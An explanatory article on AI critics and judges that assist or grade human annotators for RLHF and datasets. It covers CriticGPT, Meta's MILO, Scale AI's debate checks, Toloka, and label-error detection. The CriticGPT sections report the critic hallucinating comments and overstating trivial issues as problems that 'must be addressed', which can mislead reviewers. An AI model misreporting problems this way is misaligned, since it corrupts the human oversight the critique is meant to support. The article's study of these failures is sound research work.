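Neither set is a representative sample of the bugs in ChatGPT's code. A person had already found every bug in the natural set, so unaided contractors probably look better on it than they would on all natural bugs. That set also leaves out the mistakes that annotators usually miss, where they need help most. Because every program in both sets had a known bug, the results don't show how often CriticGPT would lead a contractor to mark down a correct program.

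### Which comments a contractor should delete

CriticGPT's review of the file-opening function from the previous section contains a valuable comment and some poor ones. ChatGPT's program should open only files inside "/safedir". It converts the requested path to a full path, then uses Python's startswith() to check that the result begins with "/safedir". The program refuses a request for "/safedir/../etc/passwd" because the full path is "/etc/passwd". But it opens "/safedir_old/passwords.txt", which is in a different directory, because that path also begins with "/safedir".

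CriticGPT pointed out this problem and another involving symbolic links, files that redirect to another location. A link inside "/safedir" can lead to a file anywhere on the computer, but the program checks only the link's own address. Both complaints are correct, and serious because the restriction was the main purpose of the task.

CriticGPT's comment recommended os.path.commonpath, which solves only one of these problems. This function finds the part of the directory path that two file paths share. "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" and "/safedir" share only "/", so a check based on it would reject the file. But the function doesn't follow links, so the program would also have to find out where each link leads, for example with os.path.realpath. The comment mentioned "a more robust method" as an alternative but didn't name one. A contractor who trusted the comment would correctly mark the program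 down but might propose an incomplete repair.

The same critique contained two weaker complaints. The first was that opening the file in read mode ignores programs that need to write to it, with a warning about opening files "without a specific mode". But the program does specify a mode, the task didn't ask for writing, and read-only access is the safer default. The second was that printing error messages could reveal sensitive details and that catching every kind of error could create security risks. These concerns can matter on a public website but are minor in a short function like this one. The critique ended by saying that these issues "must be addressed". McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstates their severity. OpenAI's announcement shows only the comment about startswith().

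A contractor with five years of Python experience could probably dismiss the complaint about read mode. A second example, a program that encrypts messages, is harder to judge. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that the program discards the authentication tag, which would let the recipient detect whether someone had altered the message. It also objected that the program imports the pycryptodome library as "Crypto" when the library's preferred name is "Cryptodome". McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments on this program is a hallucination, but they don't specify which. The comment about the name is the more likely candidate, since pycryptodome installs itself as "Crypto" and a separate version of the library uses the other name. Yet the same comment's warning about a clash with an older, insecure library is reasonable. A contractor has to look up the library to judge the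 comment, and unfamiliar libraries were one reason contractors missed bugs before they had CriticGPT's help.

People can also reject comments that are right. In a talk about OpenAI's later code reviewer, Trębacz said even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Several times, she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong and then found, after an hour's work, that it was right. McAleese and colleagues counted how many comments contractors deleted, but not how many of the deleted comments were right.

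### A second look at answers rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code, so they fell outside the area CriticGPT was trained on. They used the version without the search procedure, and this version can report that an answer has no problems. When its critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with access to the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor indicated that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second annotator gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

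The fourfold difference in how often people found serious mistakes may not be due to critiques alone, because the two groups also reviewed different kinds of answers. The 24% comes from suspicious answers reviewed with a critique, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers in general, reviewed without one.

| Share that reviewers rated much lower | Without a critique | With a critique |
|---|---:|---:|
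| "Flawless" answers in general | 6% | not measured |
| Answers in which CriticGPT found a problem | not measured | 24% |

Part of the difference comes from selection. Suppose there are 10,000 "flawless" answers and an unaided annotator would mark down 600 of them, or 6%. If CriticGPT flags 2,500 answers and all 600 are among them, the annotator would mark down 24% of the flagged answers without reading any critiques. The critiques would then have helped decide which answers to review without affecting anyone's judgement of them.

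If CriticGPT had flagged 2,500 answers at random, an unaided annotator would mark down 6% of them, and the other 18 percentage points would come from showing people the critique. Some of those additional answers might contain real mistakes that people would otherwise have missed, while others might be good answers that people marked down because of a persuasive but false critique.

The result probably reflects both which answers were flagged and what the critiques suggested to reviewers. Asking people to review the flagged answers without the critiques would have separated these two effects. To tell useful suggestions from misleading ones, the researchers would also have needed experts to check the verdicts, or a test that attached false critiques to good answers.

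McAleese and colleagues found that they could better select which answers to review by starting with those whose critiques got the highest scores from the critic's reward model. Reviews were then more likely to find a problem, and the critiques were less likely to be hallucinations. This suggests that the scores help identify which answers to check, though the reward model may also favour critiques that people find convincing.

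Contractors didn't accept every critique they were shown. In 76% of the flagged cases, they decided that the critique hadn't found a serious problem. If most of their verdicts were right, a developer who could review only 1,000 answers would find about 240 serious problems by checking flagged answers, but only about 60 by checking "flawless" answers at random.

### Choosing the correct program

The reviews and the second look both depended on people's opinions about which problems were real. In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues measured directly whether critiques lead people to the right answer. They collected difficult competition problems with tests and had ChatGPT attempt each problem repeatedly until they had one program that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors from the same pool saw both programs with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct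 program and couldn't run the code.

This is close to the choice that annotators make in RLHF, and the tests provide a gold label that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Contractors were slightly more accurate with the critiques, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, so there was plenty of room for the critiques to help.

The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing power for the task. Suppose ChatGPT solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. With 300 attempts, it has about a 95% chance of producing at least one correct program, and the tests can identify a correct one. The critic got only one attempt at each program. A model that almost always fails to solve a problem may not understand it well enough to see on one reading why a program fails.

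The critic may also have made plausible complaints about both programs. In the earlier experiments, a contractor could use any correct comment, because every program had a bug. Here, critiques help only if they make the failing program look worse than the correct one. A critic trained mostly on buggy code might wrongly criticize correct code.

The null result is not strong evidence against CriticGPT in ordinary work, because the experiment used an early version of the critic without the search procedure, gave contractors much less time per task, and used problems chosen to be hard for both them and the model. But the result limits the claim that finding more bugs leads to better choices. Although the critic clearly helped people make more correct points in their reviews, researchers found no reliable improvement when they could check the final choice.

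Later evidence from OpenAI suggests that checking code can take less computation than writing it. Trębacz and colleagues gave their newer code reviewer varying amounts of computation and counted how many known problems it found. It found a large share of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. As they reduced the computation, however, its performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people. An earlier reviewer had found the known problems and people had confirmed them, so the test left out bugs that were too hard for that reviewer to find or for people to confirm. The competition programs may have contained many such bugs.

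### Whether better reviews lead to a better model

OpenAI built CriticGPT to improve the data that trains its models, but McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on the assisted annotations. An ideal test would run RLHF twice, once with assisted annotators and once with unassisted ones, and compare the resulting models. The researchers considered this too expensive and assumed instead that catching more bugs would produce better annotations and therefore a better model.

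They also say the assumption might fail because critics can remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. Consistent mistakes can do more damage than random ones. Suppose two programs differ only in that program B has more error handling, and careful annotators prefer the simpler program A 55% of the time. If a random fifth of the annotations become coin flips, A's share falls only to 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 50% = 54%, and a reward model trained on them learns to score A higher. But if a critic always flags missing error handling and leads a random fifth of annotators to choose B, A's share falls to 0.8 × 55% = 44%. The reward model then learns to score B higher, and collecting more annotations with the same critic won't correct it.

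Nobody appears to have published the direct comparison since. The closest test is in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, where Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave the same annotators three levels of help and trained a reward model on the results. Their starting reward model averaged 71.0 across a range of benchmarks.

| What the annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
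| Model-written notes on the task and how to judge it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and leading language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Annotators worked on a different set of answers at each level of assistance so that they wouldn't remember earlier ones. Reward models that the researchers had already trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points. The notes raised the score by only 0.7 points over unaided work, and differences between the sets could account for most of that gain, but the improvement from the full procedure is too large to explain this way.

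In the full procedure, annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run code to see whether it worked. They could ask other models for advice but had to make the final decision themselves. Some of the gain may therefore come from the evidence in search results and test runs rather than from a model's opinion of the answer. The comparison also evaluated only the reward model, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot trained with it would be better. Still, it is good evidence that giving annotators more help can produce more useful training data. In a related experiment, filtering the data with language models alone raised the score by only 0.1 points, so the human annotators contributed too.

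Two other studies did train a final model, but neither gave annotators critiques. *RLTHF* (2025) used a language model to label preferences between answers, then replaced a selected 6–7% of those labels with human annotations. It trained a reward model on this mixture, used it to relabel the whole dataset, and trained a chatbot on the new labels. This chatbot beat one trained entirely on human annotations and one trained on AI labels plus the same number of randomly chosen human annotations. The choice of which examples got human labels therefore mattered, which supports using critics to decide what to review. The human annotations came from the existing dataset, so the result doesn't show what happens when people read a critique.

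Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, measured how much correcting a dataset's labels can improve a model trained on them. The task was to calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes, and the original labels came partly from GPT-4. The researchers had five copies of a newer model recalculate each score and kept the result if at least four agreed. They then trained the same model on either the old or the new labels. Training on the new labels made it 13.5 percentage points more accurate on cases that physicians had labelled. This supports the assumption that better labels produce a better model, at least when the original labels are poor, but it doesn't show that critics help people produce better labels.

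### How developers have used critics since

In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was starting to integrate models like CriticGPT into its RLHF work. It acknowledged that its trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing problems the model had invented, but gave no rate. When Trębacz and colleagues described OpenAI's methods a year and a half later, they wrote about automated checks for training models and a code reviewer for programmers, but didn't mention a critic for RLHF annotators. OpenAI may well use one, but it hasn't published results that show whether it works.

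The code reviewer resembles CriticGPT in that people decide what to do with its comments. It is much more selective, though, and comments on only 36% of the code changes written entirely by OpenAI's programming agent. More than 80% of the reactions users leave on its comments are positive. The team has also seen fewer cases where code needed a bug fix after programmers accepted it. The CriticGPT experiments lacked this kind of outcome, but the team gives no figure, and other changes at the company could have contributed. In her talk, Trębacz said that people were already starting to rely on the reviewer to verify their code.

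DeepSeek's work on mathematical proofs is a clearer example of critics helping annotators. Before automating the labelling, Shao and colleagues generated several critiques of each new proof to point out possible mistakes to the people labelling it. They noticed that checking a reported mistake was easier than finding one from scratch, and that generating more critiques raised the chance of catching a real flaw. CriticGPT's contractors experienced the same shift from finding mistakes to checking reported ones. However, the researchers didn't report how the assisted labels compared with unassisted ones. Their two observations led them to develop the automated labelling procedure described in the previous section, which later replaced the annotators.

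Other developers train critics that choose the better answer themselves. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a model to write a critique comparing two answers and then pick one. Because human critiques are expensive, it uses them for only a small part of the training data and relies on simple preferences for the rest. The model is meant to learn from those critiques what a good judge pays attention to, and then apply it to answers that no person has critiqued.

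## Models that judge annotators' work at Meta and Scale AI

CriticGPT comments on an answer so that a person can rate it. Language models can also grade the person's work, as in Meta's Model-in-the-Loop system, MILO. Its models suggest labels before the annotator starts, draft text while the annotator works, and act as a judge that grades the finished annotation. Wang and colleagues tested each of these three roles in a separate study.

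The same model family can both draft annotations and judge them. In a project where annotators wrote answers to questions about images, one version of Meta's Llama 3 supplied drafts and another graded the results. If an annotator keeps a mistake from the draft, the judge may be prone to the same mistake and miss it.

### Turning a review into a score

MILO can score a submission in two ways. When a project deducts points, every submission starts with full marks and loses a set amount for each error:

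score = 100% − points deducted for errors.

The judge checks for one type of error at a time and returns yes or no with a short explanation. If a project deducts 40 points for a false central claim and 5 for a spelling mistake, an answer with one of each scores 55%.

When a project uses grades instead, each criterion has a weight:

score = sum of weight × (grade / highest possible grade).

In the earlier example, with weights of 30%, 30% and 40% and grades of 3, 2 and 5 out of 5, the result is 0.3 × 3/5 + 0.3 × 2/5 + 0.4 × 5/5 = 70%.

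A weighted average lets good grades make up for a terrible one. With the same weights, an answer graded 1 out of 5 for truthfulness and 5 for everything else scores 76%. That answer would pass a threshold of 75%, while the one in the example would be sent back. Deducting points avoids the problem if the deduction for a false central claim is large enough to fail the answer by itself, although grades give the annotator more detailed feedback.

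### When annotators see a model's suggestion first

The suggested labels for social media comments saved Meta's annotators about 12% of their time and barely changed their overall accuracy. But overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because most of the eight yes-or-no labels were almost always or almost never true. Unaided annotators were right 99.7% of the time about whether a comment offered emotional support, but they missed all of the few comments that did.

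The results for individual labels were mixed. With suggestions, annotators found 67% of the comments that asked a meaningful question, up from 46%. But when they marked a comment as informative or insightful, they were right only 40% of the time, down from 62.5%.

Wang and colleagues also set out to measure over-reliance on the suggestions, but they don't report a direct measure. Annotators took longer on comments where they agreed less with the model (a correlation of −0.37 between agreement and time), which the paper interprets as a sign that professional annotators evaluate suggestions critically. There are other explanations. Difficult comments take longer and also cause more disagreement, and changing a pre-selected label takes extra clicks. Annotators who accepted most suggestions without much thought would also be fast when they agreed with the model.

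A better test would compare annotators who saw the model's suggestion with those who didn't, using only the comments where the suggestion was wrong. Meta had the data to do this, because both groups labelled the same comments and auditors had already labelled them.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gives more direct evidence, from an experiment with 410 crowdworkers on subjective tasks. The model's suggestions didn't make them faster, but they felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's. When the researchers evaluated the model against these assisted labels, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was up to 0.56 higher on some labels than when they used labels from unassisted people. Wang and colleagues argue that professionals are more careful than crowdworkers, which may be true, but their study doesn't establish it.

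Meta's study of written answers comes closer to measuring over-reliance. Two groups of ten annotators answered the same questions about 714 images. One group could click a button to get a draft from Llama 3 and was told to use it as a starting point, not to copy it. That group's answers were 39% longer and took 23% more time to write (436 seconds versus 354). Auditors then compared pairs of answers without knowing which annotator had seen a draft. The table shows how often each side won; the rest were ties.

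| Type of question | More helpful: with draft / without | More honest: with draft / without |
|---|---:|---:|
| All questions | 26.0% / 22.9% | 15.9% / 15.6% |
| Knowledge | 24.7% / 24.7% | 17.4% / 13.6% |
| Text in the image | 31.1% / 11.1% | 31.1% / 13.3% |
| Recognising objects | 36.9% / 17.4% | 6.5% / 30.4% |
| Describing a scene | 11.1% / 17.8% | 13.3% / 46.7% |

Honesty here means factual accuracy. Aided and unaided answers were about equally accurate overall because 494 of the 714 questions were knowledge questions, where drafts helped a little. When annotators described a scene, the unaided answer was more accurate than the aided one much more often than the reverse. There were only about 40 such questions, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is large.

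In one case, auditors penalised a description of a living room for repeating details from the draft that weren't in the picture. These probably included the draft's pumpkins and autumn leaves, which became "autumnal decorations" in the annotator's answer. The unaided annotator mentioned only a cabinet. Meta used annotations from this task to fine-tune Llama 3, so details that an early version of the model made up could end up in its training data as part of a human-written answer.

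Annotators did like the drafts, which spared them from starting with a blank page dozens of times a day. Wang and colleagues recommend telling annotators more firmly to check the facts in a draft. That might help, though these annotators had already been told in training not to copy.

### Whether Meta's judge can find poor work

The judge was Llama 3 70B without special training. For each criterion, it received the project's instructions, the annotator's answer and a definition of each grade. It then graded the answer "Good", "Minimum" or "Insufficient" and explained the grade. Seventeen researchers with annotation experience reviewed its grades for 397 answers on four criteria. They agreed with all four grades in 79.6% of cases. Agreement on individual criteria ranged from 83% for comprehensiveness to 92% for grammar and for following instructions.

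These figures are less impressive than they sound because the researchers themselves graded most answers "Good", between 81% and 96% of the time depending on the criterion and 90.3% on average. A judge that graded everything "Good" would therefore have matched 90.3% of their grades, more than the 88.9% that Meta's judge matched.

On comprehensiveness, where low grades were most common, the judge did clearly better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa that works out at about 0.34. The judge is meant to find poor answers, but Wang and colleagues don't report what share of them it found, and they warn that its recall may be low. The researchers gave low grades more often than the judge did, yet many of them complained that it was too harsh. This could happen if the judge often gave its low grades to the wrong answers.

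The study's method probably also raised the measured agreement, because the researchers saw the judge's grade before saying whether they agreed. A borderline grade is easier to accept that way than when choosing a grade from scratch. The researchers also weren't the auditors whose work the judge is meant to take over, but this matters less because Meta's researchers found in a separate check that the auditors' judgements were more than 90% accurate.

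The judge and a researcher can give the same grade for different reasons. One annotator's answer about how often to water a milkweed plant ended in a clumsy run-on sentence. A researcher graded the grammar "Minimum", citing that sentence. The judge also chose "Minimum", but its explanation was that the answer had no grammatical errors and met the "Good" standard. The study counted this as agreement because researchers were asked to compare only the grades. An annotator who received this feedback wouldn't know what to fix. DeepSeek's researchers trained a second model to deal with a similar problem in proof checking, where a score could be right even though the stated reason was wrong.

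### Solve-then-debate at Scale AI

Many of the annotations that Scale AI sells have a definite right answer, which makes a checker easier to test. Its experts write solutions to PhD-level problems in science, mathematics and other fields. One expert solves the problem, another solves it without seeing the first solution, and they discuss any disagreement before a final reviewer checks the result. In July 2025, Scale AI described an automated check that it had added to this process, called "Solve-then-Debate":

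1. Two language models solve the problem independently.
2. If they disagree with each other or with the expert's solution, they debate it over several rounds.
3. A third model gives the final verdict on the expert's answer and reasoning.

Solving the problem first makes it harder for a well-written but wrong solution to mislead the models. The debate is meant to help the third model, since seeing which of two arguments fails can be easier than solving a very hard problem.

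On Scale's most advanced dataset, this system caught 82% of wrong answers, while a single call to one model, set to its maximum reasoning level, caught 23%. The comparison did not include Scale's human reviewers. The share of correct answers wrongly flagged also rose, by an average of 29 percentage points across the test sets. Scale considers catching more errors worth the extra false flags.

Debate probably did more than make the checker flag more answers, which would catch more errors by itself. To go from catching 23% of errors to 82% by flagging extra answers at random, a checker would have to flag about 77% of the answers it had previously let through. False alarms would then have risen by much more than 29 points, unless the single model was already flagging most of the correct answers. However, the 29 points are an average over several datasets, so the increase on this one may have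 been larger or smaller.

Scale made half of the answers in each test set wrong, so these changes would add roughly one false alarm for every two extra errors caught. If only 9% of answers were wrong, they would add about five false alarms for each extra error caught.

Some of the errors were also artificial, because Scale had models write plausible wrong answers for two public sets of exam questions. Its private set used its own experts' answers, which a final human review had marked right or wrong, so it is a better guide to real work.

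Scale found larger gains with open-source models (up to 67 points more errors caught) than with closed ones (up to 35), and suggests that weaker models benefit more from collaboration. But it ran the open models on the private set and the closed models on the public sets, so the difference could instead come from the questions or the kind of errors in them.

### How much the debate itself contributes

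Scale's system differs from its single-model baseline in several ways at once: more models, two independent solutions, an argument between them and a separate judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates which parts of a debate matter. One model proposes a solution, a critic of similar strength agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The paper compares this with a setup in which the judge sees only the output of the model that proposed the solution.

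Debate helped in five of eight combinations of models and tasks, mostly by getting judges to reject more wrong solutions. On programming problems, one pair of models gained 14 percentage points in balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Unlike at Scale, debate didn't make the judges reject more correct solutions. The weakest judges gained little or nothing, because they summarised the arguments without checking them.

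The debate added almost nothing. A judge that saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement did about as well as one that also saw the rebuttals. If the same is true of Scale's system, most of its improvement may come from the independent solutions, and Scale could drop the debate. Scale didn't report a test of this.

Elasky and colleagues also found that judges tended to agree with the critic even when the critic was wrong. For one pair of models, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop occurs because critics make more mistakes on harder problems, which are also harder for the judge. Still, the researchers conclude that the judge often accepts the critic's verdict without properly checking the solution for itself, despite instructions to do so. Their critics and judges came from the same family of models, so they may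 also share weaknesses. Scale's debaters came from different developers, which should make shared mistakes less common.

### Fewer flags from the final reviewers

Scale AI also reports that, in real work, the share of items that reviewers flagged in the final human review fell from 9% to 1% after it added the debate system just before that review. This is more persuasive than a test on artificial errors, and such a large drop very likely means the system was removing a good number of mistakes.

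The reviewers' flags can undercount the errors that remain after the automated check. If 4% of items are still wrong and reviewers notice a quarter of them, they will flag only 1%. The errors that get past three models are also likely to be subtle, so reviewers may miss a larger share of them than before. They may also look less carefully if they know an item has already passed a check.

The figure also leaves out correct work that the system flagged, and Scale doesn't say how often that happened. If experts had to redo a third of their good solutions to get reviewers' flags down to 1%, the improvement required a lot of unnecessary work.

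People can find out what an automated check misses by examining a random sample of what it passed. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) did this for machine translations of test questions into Indian languages. A model judged each translation, and native speakers reviewed a random 20% of those that passed. They rejected 26.9% of the translations they reviewed, often because technical terms had been left in the original language. Among items that the model still rejected after automatic correction, 54.8% needed changes. Items the model rejected were therefore only about twice as likely to need changes as items it accepted were to be invalid. These annotations came from a machine, so the result is weak evidence about the error rate at Scale, but the same audit would have tested Scale's system much better than counting reviewers' flags.

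### Hints while experts work

Scale also tried using the debate system earlier, while experts were still writing their solutions. A language model summarised the debate into feedback on possible mistakes. The system never gave experts the answer, and separate detectors checked submissions for model-written text.

Scale AI first describes the result as an "~87% improvement in correctness" among experts who engaged with the feedback. It later explains that only 15% of contributors engaged with the suggestions, and that 87% of those, or 13% of all contributors, changed a wrong answer to a right one.

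The tool was useful for those 13%. But people choose whether to engage with a hint, and those who do may already suspect that something is wrong. Some might have found the mistake on their own or in the later discussion with another expert. A fair test would offer hints to a random half of the experts and compare the final answers of both halves, including experts who ignored the hints. It would also count the experts who changed a right answer to a wrong one, which Scale's figures don't include.

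Hints could also weaken later human checks. Scale has two experts solve each problem separately because they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. If both get hints from the same models, the hints may lead them to the same wrong answer.

### Archie

By June 2026, Scale had a broader system called Archie, short for Automated Review & Checking with Human-In-the-loop Evaluation. It covers ordinary annotation work, such as ranking answers or rewriting a bad one, as well as expert problems. Archie may use a single model call for a simple rule, but it can search the web, use other tools or run a debate for harder ones.

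Archie turns a project's specifications into a set of checks, each with a prompt describing what a model should look for. It then improves the prompts through what Scale AI calls "auto-hillclimbing", repeatedly testing a prompt on a calibration set of ideal examples and changing its wording to bring the model's verdicts closer to the human standard. This can save a lot of manual work, because small changes in wording matter. At Meta, better definitions of the criteria and errors raised the judge's precision by 11% and its recall by 6%.

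A prompt can do well on the calibration set by luck. Suppose the system tries 20 prompts on 100 examples, and each prompt would be right 80% of the time in the long run. If their mistakes are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on those examples but 80% on new work. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues limited how many times they revised their own prompts. The usual safeguard is to test the final prompt on examples that weren't used to choose it. The calibration set can also contain mistakes, which is a problem for any judge that developers tune to human labels.

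People still set the standards and review edge cases. Scale also says it doesn't deploy Archie until Archie matches expert reviewers on checks made before delivery, but it gives no figures for Archie or the reviewers. If most of the work is good, as it was at Meta, a checker could agree with the experts on nearly every item and still miss most of the bad ones.

Scale does report that AI laboratories accept 97% of its data on the first pass. It credits this to its whole quality system, which also screens contributors and looks for gaps in each dataset. There is no earlier figure to compare it with. Sama, a rival supplier, advertises a 99% acceptance rate for first batches on its sales page, *RLHF TRAINING DATA FOR LLM ALIGNMENT*.

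An acceptance rate depends on how closely the customer inspects the work. If a laboratory inspects 50 items from each batch and accepts the batch when no more than five are wrong, a supplier with a 5% error rate would have about 96% of its batches accepted. Neither company explains what its customers inspect or reject, so these figures mostly show that customers are satisfied. That is useful to know because AI laboratories are demanding customers with their own ways of testing data, but it doesn't measure how well a checker works.

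### What other companies report

Other suppliers also tend to report savings rather than errors. Uber's *Requirement Adherence*, an earlier account of the system that gives annotators feedback before they submit, reports that the system cut required audits by 80%. Uber might need fewer audits because the work improved, or because it trusts the automated check more. Uber doesn't give error rates from before and after the change, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

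*Human + AI* (Rajgarhia, Mukherji and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar project at the data company Centific. Annotators wrote more than 40,000 prompts in 13 regional language varieties, and GPT-4o checked whether each followed instructions about its subject, purpose and other features. Handling time fell by more than 40%. But annotators also got checks for length, language and repetition, and a tool that supplied the realistic fake personal details they had previously needed to research and make up, so the model's review may account for only a small part of the time saved.

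Toloka's *LLM QA*, which describes another data supplier's checking system, gives the most informative figures. Toloka runs a separate AI agent for each criterion. The agent can open web pages, view images and run code, and returns "Pass", "Fail" or "Unable to verify". It can return "Unable to verify" instead of guessing when a link is broken or the guidelines are ambiguous. If this happens often, Toloka advises the customer to rewrite the guidelines. Annotators get feedback as questions that lead them to the mistake.

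Toloka tested the agent on more than 300 real submissions from over 20 projects, and its senior reviewers decided the correct verdicts. The agent caught 79.5% of the submissions that should have failed, and 75.6% of its "Fail" verdicts were correct. About 8% of the submissions it passed should have failed. Toloka deliberately chose difficult cases, including ones where human reviewers would often disagree, so the agent may do better on routine work. But if only 9% of submissions should have failed, the same recall and false alarm rate would lower its precision to about 44%.

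Toloka argues that asking an agent to check several criteria at once produces vague verdicts. MILO and Uber's system also check criteria separately. But when Malreddy and colleagues compared Uber's approach with giving a large model all the rules at once, the combined check did better on subjective rules, with an F1 score of 0.612 compared with 0.551. This is perhaps because seeing the other rules helps when judging something like tone. The combined check did worse on formatting, which Uber checks with ordinary code, and took about 37 seconds instead of 2.3. Separate checks make sense for Uber because it needs fast feedback while people work, but a company that checks finished submissions could wait longer for results.

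AI laboratories and benchmark developers use automated review more cautiously. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, experts wrote tasks based on their jobs. OpenAI's models flagged possible problems, such as missing files or a task that was too simple. OpenAI told the experts to treat these flags as suggestions. Human reviewers then examined every task over several rounds.

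*APEX-Accounting* (2026), a set of accounting tasks for testing AI systems, runs an automated check on each task after an expert has reviewed it. Project staff audited the tasks that failed and re-reviewed about 5% of those that had been approved. Finally, independent experts solved 20 tasks from scratch. Their answer to one differed from the original, and that task went back for revision. Twenty tasks are too few to say much about the whole set, since one in 20 is compatible with a true disagreement rate from well under 1% to about 25%. But these experts hadn't seen the tasks before, so neither the original answers nor a model's opinion of them could influence their work.

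## Searching finished datasets for wrong labels

The checks at Meta and Scale AI run while people are still producing annotations. Researchers also look for wrong labels in finished datasets, including public ones that developers have used for years to train and compare models. A model learns something false from a wrong label in its training data, and a wrong label in a test set can cause a correct answer to be marked as a mistake. Researchers try to pick out a small share of suspicious labels for people to examine.

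### Confident learning

The best-known method, described in *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019), compares each label with the prediction of an ordinary classifier trained on the same dataset, and needs no language model. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used it to audit ten well-known test sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

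1. Split the dataset into parts, train the classifier on all but one, and have it predict the labels of the part it hasn't seen. Repeat until every item has a prediction. Otherwise the classifier could simply memorise the wrong labels.
2. For each class, take the items that carry its label and average the probabilities that the classifier gives to that class. This average is the class's threshold.
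3. Assign each item to the most probable class among those whose thresholds it reaches. If that isn't the class on its label, count it as a probable error.
4. Use the counts to estimate how many labels in the dataset are wrong. Flag that many items, starting with those where the given label looks least likely compared with the best alternative.

The thresholds correct for a classifier that assigns higher probabilities to some classes than to others. Suppose it gives photos labelled "leopard" an average probability of 0.9 of being leopards, but photos labelled "jaguar" an average of only 0.6 of being jaguars. A photo labelled "leopard" that gets 0.65 for jaguar then counts as a probable jaguar, but a photo labelled "jaguar" that gets 0.65 for leopard doesn't count as a probable leopard, because the classifier usually gives leopards a much higher probability.

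The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's true class. This fits the reasonable expectation that more tigers will be labelled as cheetahs than as CD players, but it doesn't account for a blurred photo of a tiger being more likely to get the wrong label than a clear one.

In the 2021 audit, five online workers reviewed each flagged item sent to them. They said whether the given label, the proposed one, both or neither fitted, and the given label stood only if at least three workers chose it. On average, they confirmed 51% of the flags. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten test sets, though later papers also cite 3.4%. It ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of online doodles. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the labels that the method didn't flag.

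Not all of the confirmed errors are clear mistakes, however. Some are doubtful labels, which are still worth knowing about. ImageNet, a large set of photos, had 2,916 confirmed errors. A majority of workers thought both labels fitted in 597 of these, and no answer got a majority in another 598. In a set of film reviews, no answer got a majority in 552 of the 725 confirmed errors.

Correcting the labels didn't change how models ranked on the two image sets that Northcutt and colleagues examined in detail. But larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, so on a dataset with more errors, the worse model could get the higher score on the usual accuracy measure.

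It is less clear that deleting flagged items improves training. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) tried this on three Russian text datasets in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*. The F1 score fell slightly on the largest dataset, fell by 0.037 on the middle one and rose by 0.013 on the smallest, which had 2,337 training items. On the two smaller datasets, deleting flagged items was better than deleting the same number at random.

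The method flagged 35% of the smallest dataset. The researchers take this as a sign of very noisy labels, though a classifier trained on so few items also makes many mistakes of its own. The gain of 0.013 corresponds to roughly four of the about 290 test items. The researchers also didn't correct the test labels, so a model trained on cleaner labels could have lost points for right answers.

### Asking several language models

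A language model can judge a label without first training on the dataset, because it can read the item and the instructions. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, tested this on four datasets about factual consistency. Each item pairs a source text with a second text, and the label records whether the second is consistent with the first. The second texts were summaries in MNBM, replies in a conversation in BEGIN, claims to verify in VitaminC and paraphrases in PAWS. The procedure had four steps:

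1. GPT-4 and PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, labelled 160 items from each dataset. Each model used four differently worded prompts, which gave eight probabilities per item.
2. The researchers averaged the eight probabilities and took the more probable label as the models' answer. Its average probability was their confidence.
3. Where this answer differed from the original label, two of the paper's authors labelled the item again. They saw neither label, worked separately and then discussed their disagreements.
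4. Their verdict became the gold label. Where the models had agreed with the original label, it stayed.

In one item from BEGIN, the source called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the reply was "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent". The models gave a 0.98 probability that the reply was consistent, and the experts also judged it consistent.

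| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Disagreements that exposed a wrong label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNBM | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The last column gives the precision of the flags, which is the third column divided by the second. Across all four datasets, the experts found the original label wrong in 84 of 182 disagreements (46%) and sided with it in the rest. Replacing every disputed label with the models' answer would therefore have done slightly more harm than good overall, and much more harm than good on PAWS.

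A confidence threshold considerably raises the share of disagreements that are human errors. When the models were more than 95% confident, that share was over two-thirds. However, the threshold also lowers recall. In one item from MNBM, the source described a 15-year-old driving a tractor as a taxi for his drunk friends, but the summary described him driving a taxi. The original label was "consistent". The models correctly rejected that label with only 81% confidence, so a 95% threshold would have missed the error.

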